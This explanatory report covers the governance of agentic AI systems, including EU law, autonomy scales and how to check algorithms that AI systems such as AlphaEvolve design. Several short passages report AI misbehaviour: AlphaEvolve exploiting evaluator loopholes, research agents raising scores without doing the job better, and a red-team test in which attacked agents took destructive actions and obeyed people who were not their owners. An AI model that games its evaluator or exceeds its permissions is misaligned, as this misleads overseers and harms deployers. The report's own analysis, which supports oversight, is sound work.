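# Governance of AI systems that design algorithms, make business decisions or maintain software

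## What are these systems, and how widely are they used?

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, agreements and company practices that determine what artificial intelligence may do and who is responsible for the results. Much of it developed around systems that produce one output at a time, such as a credit score or a translated page, for a person to act on. Some newer systems carry out longer tasks. They search for algorithms, the step-by-step procedures computers use to solve problems, and find ones that no person designed. They set prices and buy stock on a company's behalf. They also repair and update software for years, even after its original developers have moved on.

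### The terms

The usual starting point is the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Under this definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, text or decisions, that can affect the physical or a virtual world. The word "infers" covers a program that has learned from past sales how many lemons a shop will need, but not a payroll program that applies formulas a programmer typed in. European Union law follows the OECD wording closely, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows.

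"AI agent" is a looser term. The OECD's working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026) compares the definitions in 18 sources. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, all 18 mention objectives and outputs, but only four mention data. The OECD's summary of the paper, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its surroundings with a degree of autonomy and uses tools to reach specific goals. The tools are other programs, databases or payment services. The same summary describes agentic AI as several coordinated agents that divide up a complex goal and pursue it over a long period with minimal supervision. For example, a program that reorders stock is an AI agent, and a system that combines it with agents that forecast demand, negotiate with suppliers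 and assign the work is agentic AI.

Few people outside the OECD use the term this way. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition in the research literature or among AI companies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Its rival Anthropic emphasizes a language model that directs its own steps and use of tools. A program that follows a fixed script with one clever step could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, so two surveys of "agents" may be counting different things.

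The more useful distinction for governance is between capability, which is what a system can do, and autonomy, which is how much of that it may do without being asked. Suppose a company gives a language model read-only access to its accounts. The model can draft a payment, and a clerk decides whether to send it. The company then gives the same model the bank login and a program that feeds each result back to it as the start of the next step. The model is no more capable than before, but it can now spend money overnight. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of legal definitions, argues that lawmakers keep confusing capability with autonomy. It attributes autonomy to what surrounds a model: the standing instructions, the permissions to call other programs, the restrictions that confine the software and the code that keeps the loop running. A rule that covers only the model would leave these out.

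In this report, a "highly autonomous system" is an AI system that chooses its own intermediate steps and carries them out without approval for each one, whatever its raw ability. Ability still matters, since a model that plans badly will accomplish little, however many permissions it has. The OECD paper has a four-step scale of autonomy, from systems that only recommend to systems that act with no person involved.

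The legal roles follow from how companies build these products. A model is the trained component that turns input into output. It becomes an AI system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The provider is the company or person that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. In an example from the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page, the developer of a CV-screening tool is the provider and a bank that screens applicants with it is the deployer. A retailer that builds its own ordering system around a large laboratory's general-purpose model is both the provider and the deployer of that system, while the laboratory remains the provider of the model.

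### An ordinary day's work

The days below are invented, but nothing in them is exotic.

A delivery company wants a quicker way to decide which parcels go in which van. In the morning, an engineer writes a simple program that does the job and an evaluator, which runs any candidate program on last year's deliveries and returns a score, or zero if a parcel gets left behind. The AI system rewrites parts of the program, the evaluator scores the new version, and the system keeps the best versions to build on in the next round. This continues through the afternoon and night, producing thousands of candidates that nobody reads. The next morning, the engineer has a program that scores higher than the original but may contain a step the engineer cannot explain. People decided only what the evaluator should reward and whether to use the final program.

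Before dawn, an agent at a supermarket chain reviews the previous day's sales, the weather forecast and the prices on competitors' websites. It marks down strawberries that are close to their sell-by date, raises the price of charcoal ahead of a warm weekend, and sends orders to suppliers. Managers have limited price changes to 10% a day, and a buyer must approve any order above a certain sum. By lunchtime, the buyer has approved four orders, and the agent has changed several thousand prices that no one will check individually. An order commits the chain to a supplier once it is sent, whereas an unproven algorithm can be set aside until someone has time to test it.

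The third example is a day of maintenance on an invoicing program that a few hundred small firms use. A customer reports that it crashes on 29 February. An agent reproduces the crash, finds and corrects the faulty lines, runs the program's tests and submits the change, which an engineer skims and approves. Around noon, the developers who maintain a library (outside code that the program relies on) publish a security fix. The agent installs the new version and changes forty places in the program that depended on the old one. Each change is routine, but after two years of them, little may be left of the program that someone originally tested and approved.

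### How many organisations use them

The broadest recent figures come from *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 about AI at their own organisations, and defined agents as systems built on large general models and "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". Among respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation had moved beyond experiments and pilots and was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

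The shares for any single function are much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* lists them:

| Business function | Respondents whose organisation is scaling agents there |
|---|---|
| IT | 12% |
| Knowledge management | 11% |
| Software engineering | 10% |
| Service operations | 9% |
| Product or service development | 9% |
| Marketing and sales | 8% |
| Human resources | 7% |
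| Risk, legal and compliance | 5% |
| Strategy and corporate finance | 5% |
| Supply chain or inventory management | 5% |
| Manufacturing | 3% |

Software maintenance belongs mostly in the survey's IT and software engineering categories. Pricing falls somewhere under marketing and sales, and stock ordering under supply chain, where agents are rarer in both cases. The survey has no category for algorithm design, so it doesn't measure how common that work is.

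These percentages are based on what employees and executives report about their employers. They do not measure how many agents an organisation uses or how many decisions those agents make, and the table does not separate organisations whose agents need approval at every step from those whose agents need none. The sample also leans towards large companies, as 36% of respondents worked for organisations above the billion-dollar line, which very few companies worldwide reach. The results depend on the wording of the question too. When Tinkoff and colleagues asked about types of tool instead of business functions, about two in ten respondents said that their organisation was scaling software coding agents, twice the share in the software engineering row. In addition, 32% said that their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build it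 with such tools. Those organisations then have to maintain code that a vendor would otherwise have maintained.

Programmers' own accounts are similar but express more doubt. The OECD paper draws on a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with more than 49,000 responses. About half of the respondents either already used AI agents at work or planned to, and 38% had no plans to. PPC Land reports that more than 80% had some concern about the accuracy of agents, and about as many had concerns about security and privacy. The OECD summary warns against treating adoption as a sign of maturity, which seems fair given these numbers.

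The companies that build the models are at the far end of the range. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports, citing the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, that the company's model Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Both figures measure quantity of code, and as Montoro points out, the company does not specify what counts as a contribution. A thousand lines of routine tests might count as much as a thousand lines of a product's core code. The figures also do not show who decided what to write or who approved it.

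Anthropic has published another figure that comes closer to that question. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development on its models in August 2026, up from none in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, with people still supervising. About 90% of the work was done "in collaboration" with Claude, which by the company's definition covers "large chunks of work under close human direction". This is a different measure from the 90% figure for code. Around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic that month. Anthropic makes and sells the tool, so it is hardly a typical user, and its numbers are better evidence of what is possible than of what happens in an ordinary office.

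### The tools of governance

Governments and companies have several kinds of instrument for steering such systems, and they differ most in what happens to someone who ignores them.

Principles are the lightest form of AI governance. Governments agree on goals such as transparency or safety, as in the OECD AI Principles, but no court can punish a company for falling short of them. Lawyers call principles, voluntary codes and official guidance "soft law". Legislators can make parts of soft law binding by borrowing from it, as the EU did for its legal definition of an AI system. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, but it usually binds companies only after a state has written its terms into national law.

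Legislation binds companies directly, and the broadest example for AI is the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring. Providers of high-risk systems must assess and reduce risks, keep logs, document the system and make human oversight possible, which means that a person can understand, check, correct or stop what the system does. Chatbots and AI-generated content are subject to disclosure rules. The Act places no new obligations on other systems, which the European Commission estimated, when it drafted the law, would make up 85% of AI systems. The high-risk level covers safety components of products such as lifts, and listed uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and migration. A system's level depends on its intended purpose, so an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk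 and one that prices strawberries ordinarily is not, however little supervision they have. Agents have no separate category, but the Commission says the definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them. Rules for the models have applied since August 2025. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but legislators have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

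The duties for high-risk systems were delayed partly because technical standards were late. Standards bodies write these documents to set out in detail how to test a system or what to log. Companies can choose whether to follow them, but in the EU a provider that builds a high-risk system to the official European standards is presumed to comply with the law, while a provider that doesn't has to show that its system complies. The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, and they missed the August 2025 deadline. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities to check compliance as reasons for the change. An annex to the same regulation classifies the technologies that independent assessment bodies may examine, and it lists agentic AI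 under "other emerging AI technologies".

Liability is the duty to pay for harm, and a court usually imposes it after the harm has happened. It doesn't require a regulator or a list of risky uses, and the prospect of paying large damages can make a company careful well before anyone sues. But the injured person has to find someone to sue and, in most cases, show that the defendant was at fault or sold a defective product. If the supermarket's agent causes harm, the defendant might be the chain, the firm that built the agent or the laboratory that trained the model, and each can blame the other two.

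## What sets them apart from other AI systems for the purposes of governance?

Much AI regulation, including the EU's AI Act, follows the pattern of product safety law. A company builds a lift, states what it is for, shows that it is safe and sells it to someone who uses it as intended. Agents fit this pattern badly. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) summarises legal scholars' view that the Act assumes separate technical objects, stable risks and companies with fixed roles, and that these assumptions hold less well when a system adapts, delegates and acts through other programs. AI rules also tend to assume that a system has a stated purpose and that a person takes the final decision.

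### Where the usual assumptions fail

An inspector first has to decide what counts as part of an agent. The model comes from a laboratory, the payment service from a bank and the permissions from the deployer, and replacing any of them can change what the agent does. Testing the parts separately isn't enough, because they can do more in combination. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a system at their employer, the oil company ExxonMobil, that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Each agent in it has a narrow job, but together they break down a general request, trace the cause of a gap and start the repair, so Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system a level above the individual agents. Algorithm design raises a different problem. Once an AI system has found a better way to load vans, the delivery company may keep only the resulting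 program, which may contain no learned component. It is doubtful that a rule for AI systems would cover that program.

The AI Act's risk levels depend on a system's intended purpose, but a company that sells a general-purpose agent can't know whether its customers will use it to order groceries or shortlist job applicants. Nannini and colleagues say the company can either exclude sensitive uses, by contract and by technical means, or build to the strictest standard that any foreseeable use would require. A customer who uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose anyway takes on the provider's duties, but may lack access to the model and the records needed to perform them. A maintenance agent's purpose is easy to state, such as keeping the invoicing program working, but that purpose hardly limits what the agent may do to achieve it.

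Rules for lending and hiring are often written for a system that recommends and a person who decides. The AI Act is more flexible. Nannini and colleagues point out that it requires the ability to intervene only where this is "appropriate and proportionate", with a stricter rule for biometric identification. A pricing agent's work has no clear moment of decision, because no single price change is large enough to put before a manager, although together the changes determine what a town pays for food. A human veto also doesn't always make a system safer, even if someone can keep up with it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report, gives the example of a driver who takes over from an automated car because they haven't noticed black ice and can't understand why the car is going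 so carefully.

Approval before sale covers the version that someone tested. The same technical report warns that continuous learning undermines testing, because the system's behaviour gradually moves away from what the testers examined. An agent can also change without learning, for instance when the deployer connects a new tool or the laboratory replaces the underlying model. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the vocabulary standard of the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, anticipates some of this by including continuous validation and re-evaluation among the stages of an AI system's life. EU law has a test for "substantial modification" after sale, but an agent that maintains software makes modifications routinely.

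An injured customer, or an authority investigating a complaint, needs to know who made a system and who was using it. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a think-tank policy brief, describes a "many hands" problem, in which separate companies may collect the data, train the model, write the surrounding software and design the interface, and the agent may then pass part of its task to agents from other makers. People may not realise they are dealing with an agent, or know whose it is. Identifying the maker may not help much, since an index of 30 agent products cited by Nannini and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations.

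Much of this is also true of other software. Ordinary software gets updates every week, and spreadsheets have no single purpose. Interface concedes that many of the difficulties arise with software in general, but argues that autonomy makes them significantly worse. Measuring autonomy is therefore important, but the available scales measure different things.

### Three scales of autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, define five levels by how far the model, rather than a programmer, determines what a program does. An accounts office can illustrate them. In a "simple processor", the model doesn't affect what the program does next; for example, it summarises an invoice and the program prints the summary. A "router" chooses between branches that a programmer wrote, such as "pay"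 and "query". At the "tool call" level, the model chooses a function and fills in details such as the payee and the amount. A "multi-step agent" also decides whether to continue, so it can check an order, email the supplier and look again the next day, but only with functions that people gave it. In a "fully autonomous agent", the highest level, the model writes and runs new code.

The paper defines that top level in two ways. Its table of levels includes any model that creates and executes new code. The definition in its introduction is narrower and requires that the system be able to write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that runs its programs in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer, meets the broad definition but perhaps not the narrow one.

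The ISO/IEC scale classifies systems by the level of outside intervention and does not consider code. With no automation, an operator fully controls the system. With assistance, the system helps the operator. With partial automation, some sub-functions run by themselves, but the system remains under outside control. With conditional automation, the system sustains a specific performance while someone is ready to take over. With high automation, the system carries out parts of its mission without intervention, and with full automation, it carries out all of it.

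The standard then places autonomy above full automation, and defines an autonomous system as one that can modify its goals or its intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight. An agent that paid all of a company's invoices for ten years without human intervention would be fully automated, but that wouldn't make it autonomous in this sense. Nannini and colleagues assign this top level to "the domain of science fiction". It is also hard to reconcile with the standard's own definition of an AI system, which generates outputs for "human-defined objectives". But the definition of autonomy leaves unclear whether choosing a new sub-goal counts as modifying a goal, and if it does, the top level is much less far-fetched.

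*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) treats levels of automation, up to full automation, as degrees of supervision. It has a separate scale for capability, from systems that always give the same output for the same input to systems that can modify or copy themselves. Zheng and colleagues offer companies a procedure based on a similar separation, which rates what an agent can do from C1 to C5 and what the organisation allows it to do from A1 to A5.

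| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or returns results when called | "Hands on": a person starts each limited task |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | "Instructions on": the agent advises and people carry everything out |
| 3 | Plans, uses tools and completes tasks that people define | "Eyes on": the agent acts under supervision, with approval, a way to reverse the action, or other safeguards |
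| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | "Mind on": people set goals and limits but do not approve individual steps |
| 5 | Monitors, adapts and runs whole operations | "Mind off": people set policies and delegate the decisions |

Reviewers first establish the system's capability level, which limits how much permission it can be given. They then lower the permission, if necessary, until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the application. The decision depends heavily on whether someone can undo the system's actions. A coding agent's change to a repository can usually be undone, but a command to an industrial chemical process cannot.

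The drilling-data system has capability C4, but ExxonMobil runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act at level 3, but the company restricts it to advice, at A2, because a wrong choice of equipment is largely irreversible once the equipment is down a well. Separating what a system can do from what it is allowed to do is useful, though the evidence for the framework is thin. Both examples come from the authors' own company, and the paper leaves measuring how much reviewers' judgements vary to future work.

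The ceiling also looks wrong for simple systems. A card-fraud filter does little more than recognise patterns, which would make it C1 and limit it to A1, where a person starts every task. Yet banks routinely let such filters block payments unattended. The paper's text allows a less capable system more freedom within a narrow scope, but its table of capability levels does not.

### One invoice-paying agent on all three

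Suppose a company tells an agent to pay all its bills on time. The agent reads invoices from an inbox, matches them to purchase orders, emails suppliers about discrepancies and makes the payments. It may make payments of up to €5,000 by itself, and a clerk approves anything larger. When a supplier uses an unfamiliar file format, the agent writes a short program to read the file and runs it in a sandbox. The first row of the table below classifies this agent, and each of the other rows classifies a version with one feature changed.

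| Version | Mitchell and colleagues | ISO/IEC | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Fully autonomous on the broad definition, multi-step on the narrow one | High automation | C4; A4 for small payments, A3 for large ones |
| Cannot write programs | Multi-step agent | High automation | No change |
| Clerk approves every payment | No change | Partial automation | C4; A3 throughout |
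| No payment limit and no clerk | No change | Full automation | C4; A4 throughout |

Some of these entries are debatable. For instance, the company might consider the €5,000 limit a sufficient safeguard to put the small payments at A3. The agent's ratings would still differ between the scales. Having a clerk approve every payment lowers the agent on two of the scales, but not on that of Mitchell and colleagues. Taking away its ability to write programs lowers it only on their scale. Whether the payments are for €50 or €50,000 matters only in the framework of Zheng and colleagues, through the reviewers' judgement of risk.

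A company's choice of autonomy scale could affect who pays for a mistaken transfer. Interface proposes a five-level scale, based partly on Hugging Face's, as a guide to liability. The user would bear most of the liability at the low levels, and the developer would bear a growing share as autonomy rises. The phrase "fully autonomous" is also unreliable as a legal term because its meaning varies. Mitchell and colleagues use it to describe code, Nannini and colleagues use it for what ISO/IEC calls full automation, and *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) uses it for systems at the top of a three-level scale that lack responsible human oversight. A ban on "fully autonomous AI" would cover different products under each definition.

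### A difference of kind or of degree?

Mitchell and colleagues believe that developers should not build agents that write and run their own code. At each higher level of autonomy, people decide less, so a model's errors spread further. A misreading can lead the agent to use the wrong tool, and mistakes compound over many steps. Actions that are harmless individually can also combine into something harmful. Up to the multi-step level, developers still control which code the agent can reach and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code may find ways to act that no developer foresaw, including ways around the safeguards. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit that would offset this risk, and prefer "semi-autonomous" systems that keep some human control. They reply to those who want to build artificial general intelligence that it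 too should remain under a degree of human control.

The argument draws on a review of product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, which the paper sorts under 14 values such as privacy, safety and efficiency. The review consists of reasoning about risks, without counting incidents or comparing accident rates between levels. The paper's best-known precedent is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. The incident is a strong case for keeping people in charge of irreversible decisions, but it has little to do with whether a computer may write its own code.

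A more practical objection is that running self-written code is now routine. Nannini and colleagues list coding agents that generate code, run tests, fix errors and deploy the result to a trial environment among ordinary products. Zheng and colleagues place an agent that writes and runs code to analyse a dataset at C3, the middle of their capability scale, and describe it as a "junior operator". Under the broad definition of full autonomy, developers should not have built any of these agents. The narrow definition exempts agents that stay within fixed constraints, but whether an agent is exempt then depends on how good its constraints are, which is a matter of degree.

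The risk may still be real even though use is routine. Nannini and colleagues cite a test in which researchers attacked deployed agents that had email, persistent memory and direct access to the command line. The agents carried out destructive actions, obeyed people who weren't their owners and enabled a partial takeover of the system. The test supports strict limits on what such agents can access, but it does not show that code-writing was the cause, because the agents had several other powers.

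The European Commission sees no need for a new legal category because the existing definitions in the EU's AI Act cover agents. According to the Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an official answer to a common question, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its provider. Autonomy alone does not make a system high-risk, but high-risk systems need more oversight the more autonomous they are. The Commission describes its views on agents as "only preliminary".

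Nannini and colleagues accept the Act's approach and try to make it workable. They classify an agent by its domain, its external actions and the people whose rights those actions affect. Most agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls tools, so the design is a poor guide to which law applies. An agent that summarises meetings, for instance, is subject only to transparency duties under the AI Act. The invoice agent handles personal data, so data protection law applies to it, and it would become high-risk if it also assessed people's creditworthiness. The provider's first task is therefore to list the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The same type of action may also need different oversight from case to case, for example when a credit score is close to the threshold for refusal.

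This is the most useful of the proposals for business agents, because a company can check the list against bank permissions and access rights. It works less well for algorithm design, because a system that searches for a better routing program may take no external action, and the people at risk are those who later depend on the program. An inventory is also of little use unless it is complete, and an agent that can write code can produce actions that nobody listed. To partly remedy this, Nannini and colleagues enforce permissions outside the model. An agent that summarises email, for example, should have read-only access, because an instruction not to delete anything is not a security control. Code-writing therefore matters to their scheme too, because it makes the inventory unreliable unless something other than the model limits what the code can reach.

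The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would oppose giving these systems special status. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades because people and organisations had to change along with them. "Normal" here means that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, not that it is unimportant. They expect this control to come from methods already used in other fields, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes, and the computer security rule that a program should have no more access than it needs. They also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

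Low adoption in most business functions fits this picture of slow change, but Anthropic's heavy use of its own agents fits it less well. The opposing camps are closer on practical measures than their papers' titles suggest. Mitchell and colleagues also ask for override mechanisms and clear limits on what agents may do. The camps mainly disagree about whether such limits will hold once a system can devise its own ways to reach a goal, and the evidence so far doesn't settle that.

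For most purposes, then, the difference is one of degree, and a regulator can handle it by adjusting permissions and oversight to the task. A sharper break comes where a system can take actions that nobody anticipated and nothing outside the model prevents. The properties that call for special treatment are these:

- The system takes steps with outside effects, some of them irreversible, that no person approved individually.
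- It can reach a goal by means that nobody listed in advance, including programs it writes itself.
- The deployer can widen its permissions without changing the model, so a test of the model alone will not reveal its autonomy.
- It can produce results, such as a new algorithm, that people use without being able to explain them fully.
- The system, or the software it maintains, keeps changing after someone has tested and approved it.
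- Several companies each control a part of it, and none of them controls the whole.

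## How can people check an algorithm that an AI system designed?

An AI-designed algorithm can do harm only once people use it, so most protection has to come from checking it beforehand. What those checks can achieve depends on how the system finds its programs.

### The design loop

The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced in May 2025. A person supplies three things, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) lists as instructions, a first version of the program and an evaluator. The first version can be crude. The system then repeats four steps:

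1. It selects some of the better programs found so far and puts them into a prompt, together with the instructions.
2. Language models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies a wide range of ideas, and a more capable one supplies fewer but better suggestions.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The system stores the correct programs with the highest scores, while preserving some variety in length and complexity, and starts again.

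A run can involve thousands of proposals and produce hundreds of lines of code. The results below come from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) and its progress report, *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

| Task | Reported result | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of worldwide computing capacity on average | 2025 |
| A core calculation in training Google's Gemini models | 23% faster, which cut training time by 1% | 2025 |
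| Multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications, against 49 with a method from 1969 | 2025 |
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants | 2026 |
| Planning power flows in electricity grids | An AI model finds feasible solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% | 2026 |
| Routing at the logistics company FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient, saving over 15,000 km a year | 2026 |

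Google also sells the tool, so it benefits if these figures look good. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, announced a version for selected customers, and Google made it generally available in July 2026. But the use in data centres goes beyond a laboratory demonstration, and *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey, finds that AlphaEvolve is the only one of several similar systems with reported use in production. The saving in Gemini's training also means that AlphaEvolve has helped to build the models it runs on, a modest case of AI systems working on their successors.

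### What the evaluator decides

People can steer the search with advice. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem wrote the instructions. In one experiment, they told it only that a better solution existed, and it immediately found better ones than before. Advice changes which programs the models propose, but the evaluator determines which survive. Google Cloud describes the commercial product as optimising code explicitly against the customer's scoring function. Anything the customer cares about but leaves out of that function has no effect on the score.

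Suppose a company has one machine, which runs one job at a time and cannot interrupt it. A one-minute job arrives every minute, and a ten-minute job is already waiting at the start of an eight-hour day. An AI system designs the scheduler, the program that chooses which job to run next, and the evaluator scores it only on the average wait. If the scheduler starts the ten-minute job after *t* minutes, that job waits *t* minutes. Every short job that arrives from then on waits ten minutes, because the machine has no spare time in which to catch up. The day has 480 short jobs, so the total wait in minutes is:

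*t* + 10 × (480 − *t*) = 4,800 − 9*t*

Each minute of delay to the long job therefore reduces the total by nine minutes. Starting it immediately gives an average wait of about ten minutes, while running it after the short jobs gives an average of about one minute. If short jobs keep arriving through the night, the scheduler with the best score never runs the long job, which is unacceptable to whoever is waiting for it.

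The company could fix this by giving a score of zero to any scheduler that keeps a job waiting for more than an hour. The best program would then start the long job after 60 minutes, and the average wait would rise to almost nine minutes. Whoever writes the evaluator decides, knowingly or not, whether the long job is worth a ten-minute delay to each of the 420 short jobs that follow.

Google's scheduler, Borg, is far more complicated, but its evaluators work similarly. AlphaEvolve developed its rule for Borg in a simulator built from records of past workloads. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) describes a "digital twin" of Borg that recreates the recorded state of real groups of machines, runs a scheduling algorithm on them and measures their combined productivity. A combined figure could hide long waits for a few jobs, which is a reason to check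 individual waits as well, though not evidence that Borg has this problem.

An evaluator can also measure the right property inaccurately. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of solving the problem. Some loopholes arose because a condition had to hold everywhere, but the evaluator checked it at only a limited number of points. For example, if a curve must never fall below zero, a program can score well with a curve that dips below zero between the checked points.

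Writing an evaluator can be quick. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a mathematical problem in a few hours or less. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that led to valid solutions. This difference may arise because people often learn what an evaluator should contain only after seeing what a bad one produces.

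### Testing, reading and proof

Some results are easy to check, however they were found. AlphaEvolve found a way to arrange 593 spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere without overlapping. A mathematician can confirm this by calculating the distances between them, without reading the program that found the arrangement. A scheduler is harder to check because it will keep making choices in conditions that nobody has seen yet.

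People usually test an algorithm by running it on a range of cases and examining the results. These cases must not have been used in the search for the algorithm, because the candidate that scored best in the search may have done so partly by chance. Suppose 1,000 programs are equally good but their scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest score will typically be about three points above the average, and this lead will disappear on new data.

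Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used hidden data in this way in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Their system rewrote the code of an AI research agent and accepted a rewrite only if the new agent's solutions did better on data that the agent had never seen. It accepted seven of 99 proposals in eight days. The researchers then measured how often the agents raised their scores on a separate set of tasks without doing the job better. The rate fell from 55% to 32% over the run, compared with 39% for an agent engineered by people. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the hidden data, and 32% is still high, so hidden tests look worthwhile but insufficient.

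Tests also cover only the conditions of the period their data comes from. If last year's records include quiet nights, the scheduler will run the long jobs then and pass. When business grows and the nights become busy, it will stop running them.

An engineer who reads the scheduler's code might notice this within minutes, since a rule that always picks the shortest job obviously disadvantages long ones. Reading the code is useful even when a program has passed every test, because readers have expectations that nobody thought to put into the evaluator. Google DeepMind lists human-readable code among the advantages of the Borg rule, because engineers can interpret it, predict its behaviour and correct it. Not every design is so easy to understand. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, described a later AlphaEvolve circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into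 its next generation of AI chips. Georgiev and colleagues mostly had AlphaEvolve develop programs that search for a solution. They found these programs hard to interpret, and the final result often came from a chain of specialised ones. They could accept that because they had a finished mathematical object to examine, but a bank or a grid operator may not have one.

Formal verification uses a computer instead of a human reader to check a proof. Someone writes an exact statement of what a program does or what a theorem claims, and a proof checker confirms that every step of the proof follows from the previous ones. In 2025, researchers still rarely used it on AlphaEvolve's discoveries. Georgiev and colleagues obtained a full proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, for one relatively simple construction, but they checked the harder proofs by hand.

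On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. About 45% of them came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), which left roughly 400 for human readers. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). A proof checker rejects a step that depends on such an error, but if someone copies the wrong sign into the theorem's statement, it will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) imagine almost anyone being able to produce a comparable batch for a few dollars. There would then be far too few qualified people to read the results.

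Proofs about software now take less human effort as well. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. By comparison, verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

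Claude proved quite a narrow statement about one of these libraries, for a family of processors called RISC-V. The statement is that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, including inputs that no tester would think to try. It doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that run several threads, or other programs that use the library differently. It also doesn't show that the test programs return correct answers.

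The same limits apply to the scheduler. An AI system could prove that the scheduler always picks the shortest waiting job, and the ten-minute job would still never run. A proof that no job waits longer than an hour would be more useful, but no scheduler can guarantee this in all conditions. If a new ten-minute job arrived every hour in addition to the short ones, the machine would receive 70 minutes of work per hour and the queue would grow without limit. The proof therefore has to assume a limit on how much work arrives, and it guarantees nothing on days when more arrives.

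Even with a perfect proof, a person has to read the statement it proves and the assumptions behind it. This is usually less work than reading the whole program. Companies should be least willing to hand this step to the system that wrote the proof, because it is the only check that what was proved is what people wanted.

### What a regulator could demand

Investigators should first ask for a record of the evaluator and the search. If they have only the finished scheduler, they can see that it neglects long jobs, but not whether anyone considered those jobs. The record should contain the evaluator, its test data, the instructions, the first program and the model versions. It should also state how many candidates the system tried, since a small lead is weaker evidence after 10,000 attempts than after ten. Running the search again can't reliably replace the record, because the search involves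 chance and may produce a different program. Keeping the record should take little extra work, as the system has to store programs and scores anyway.

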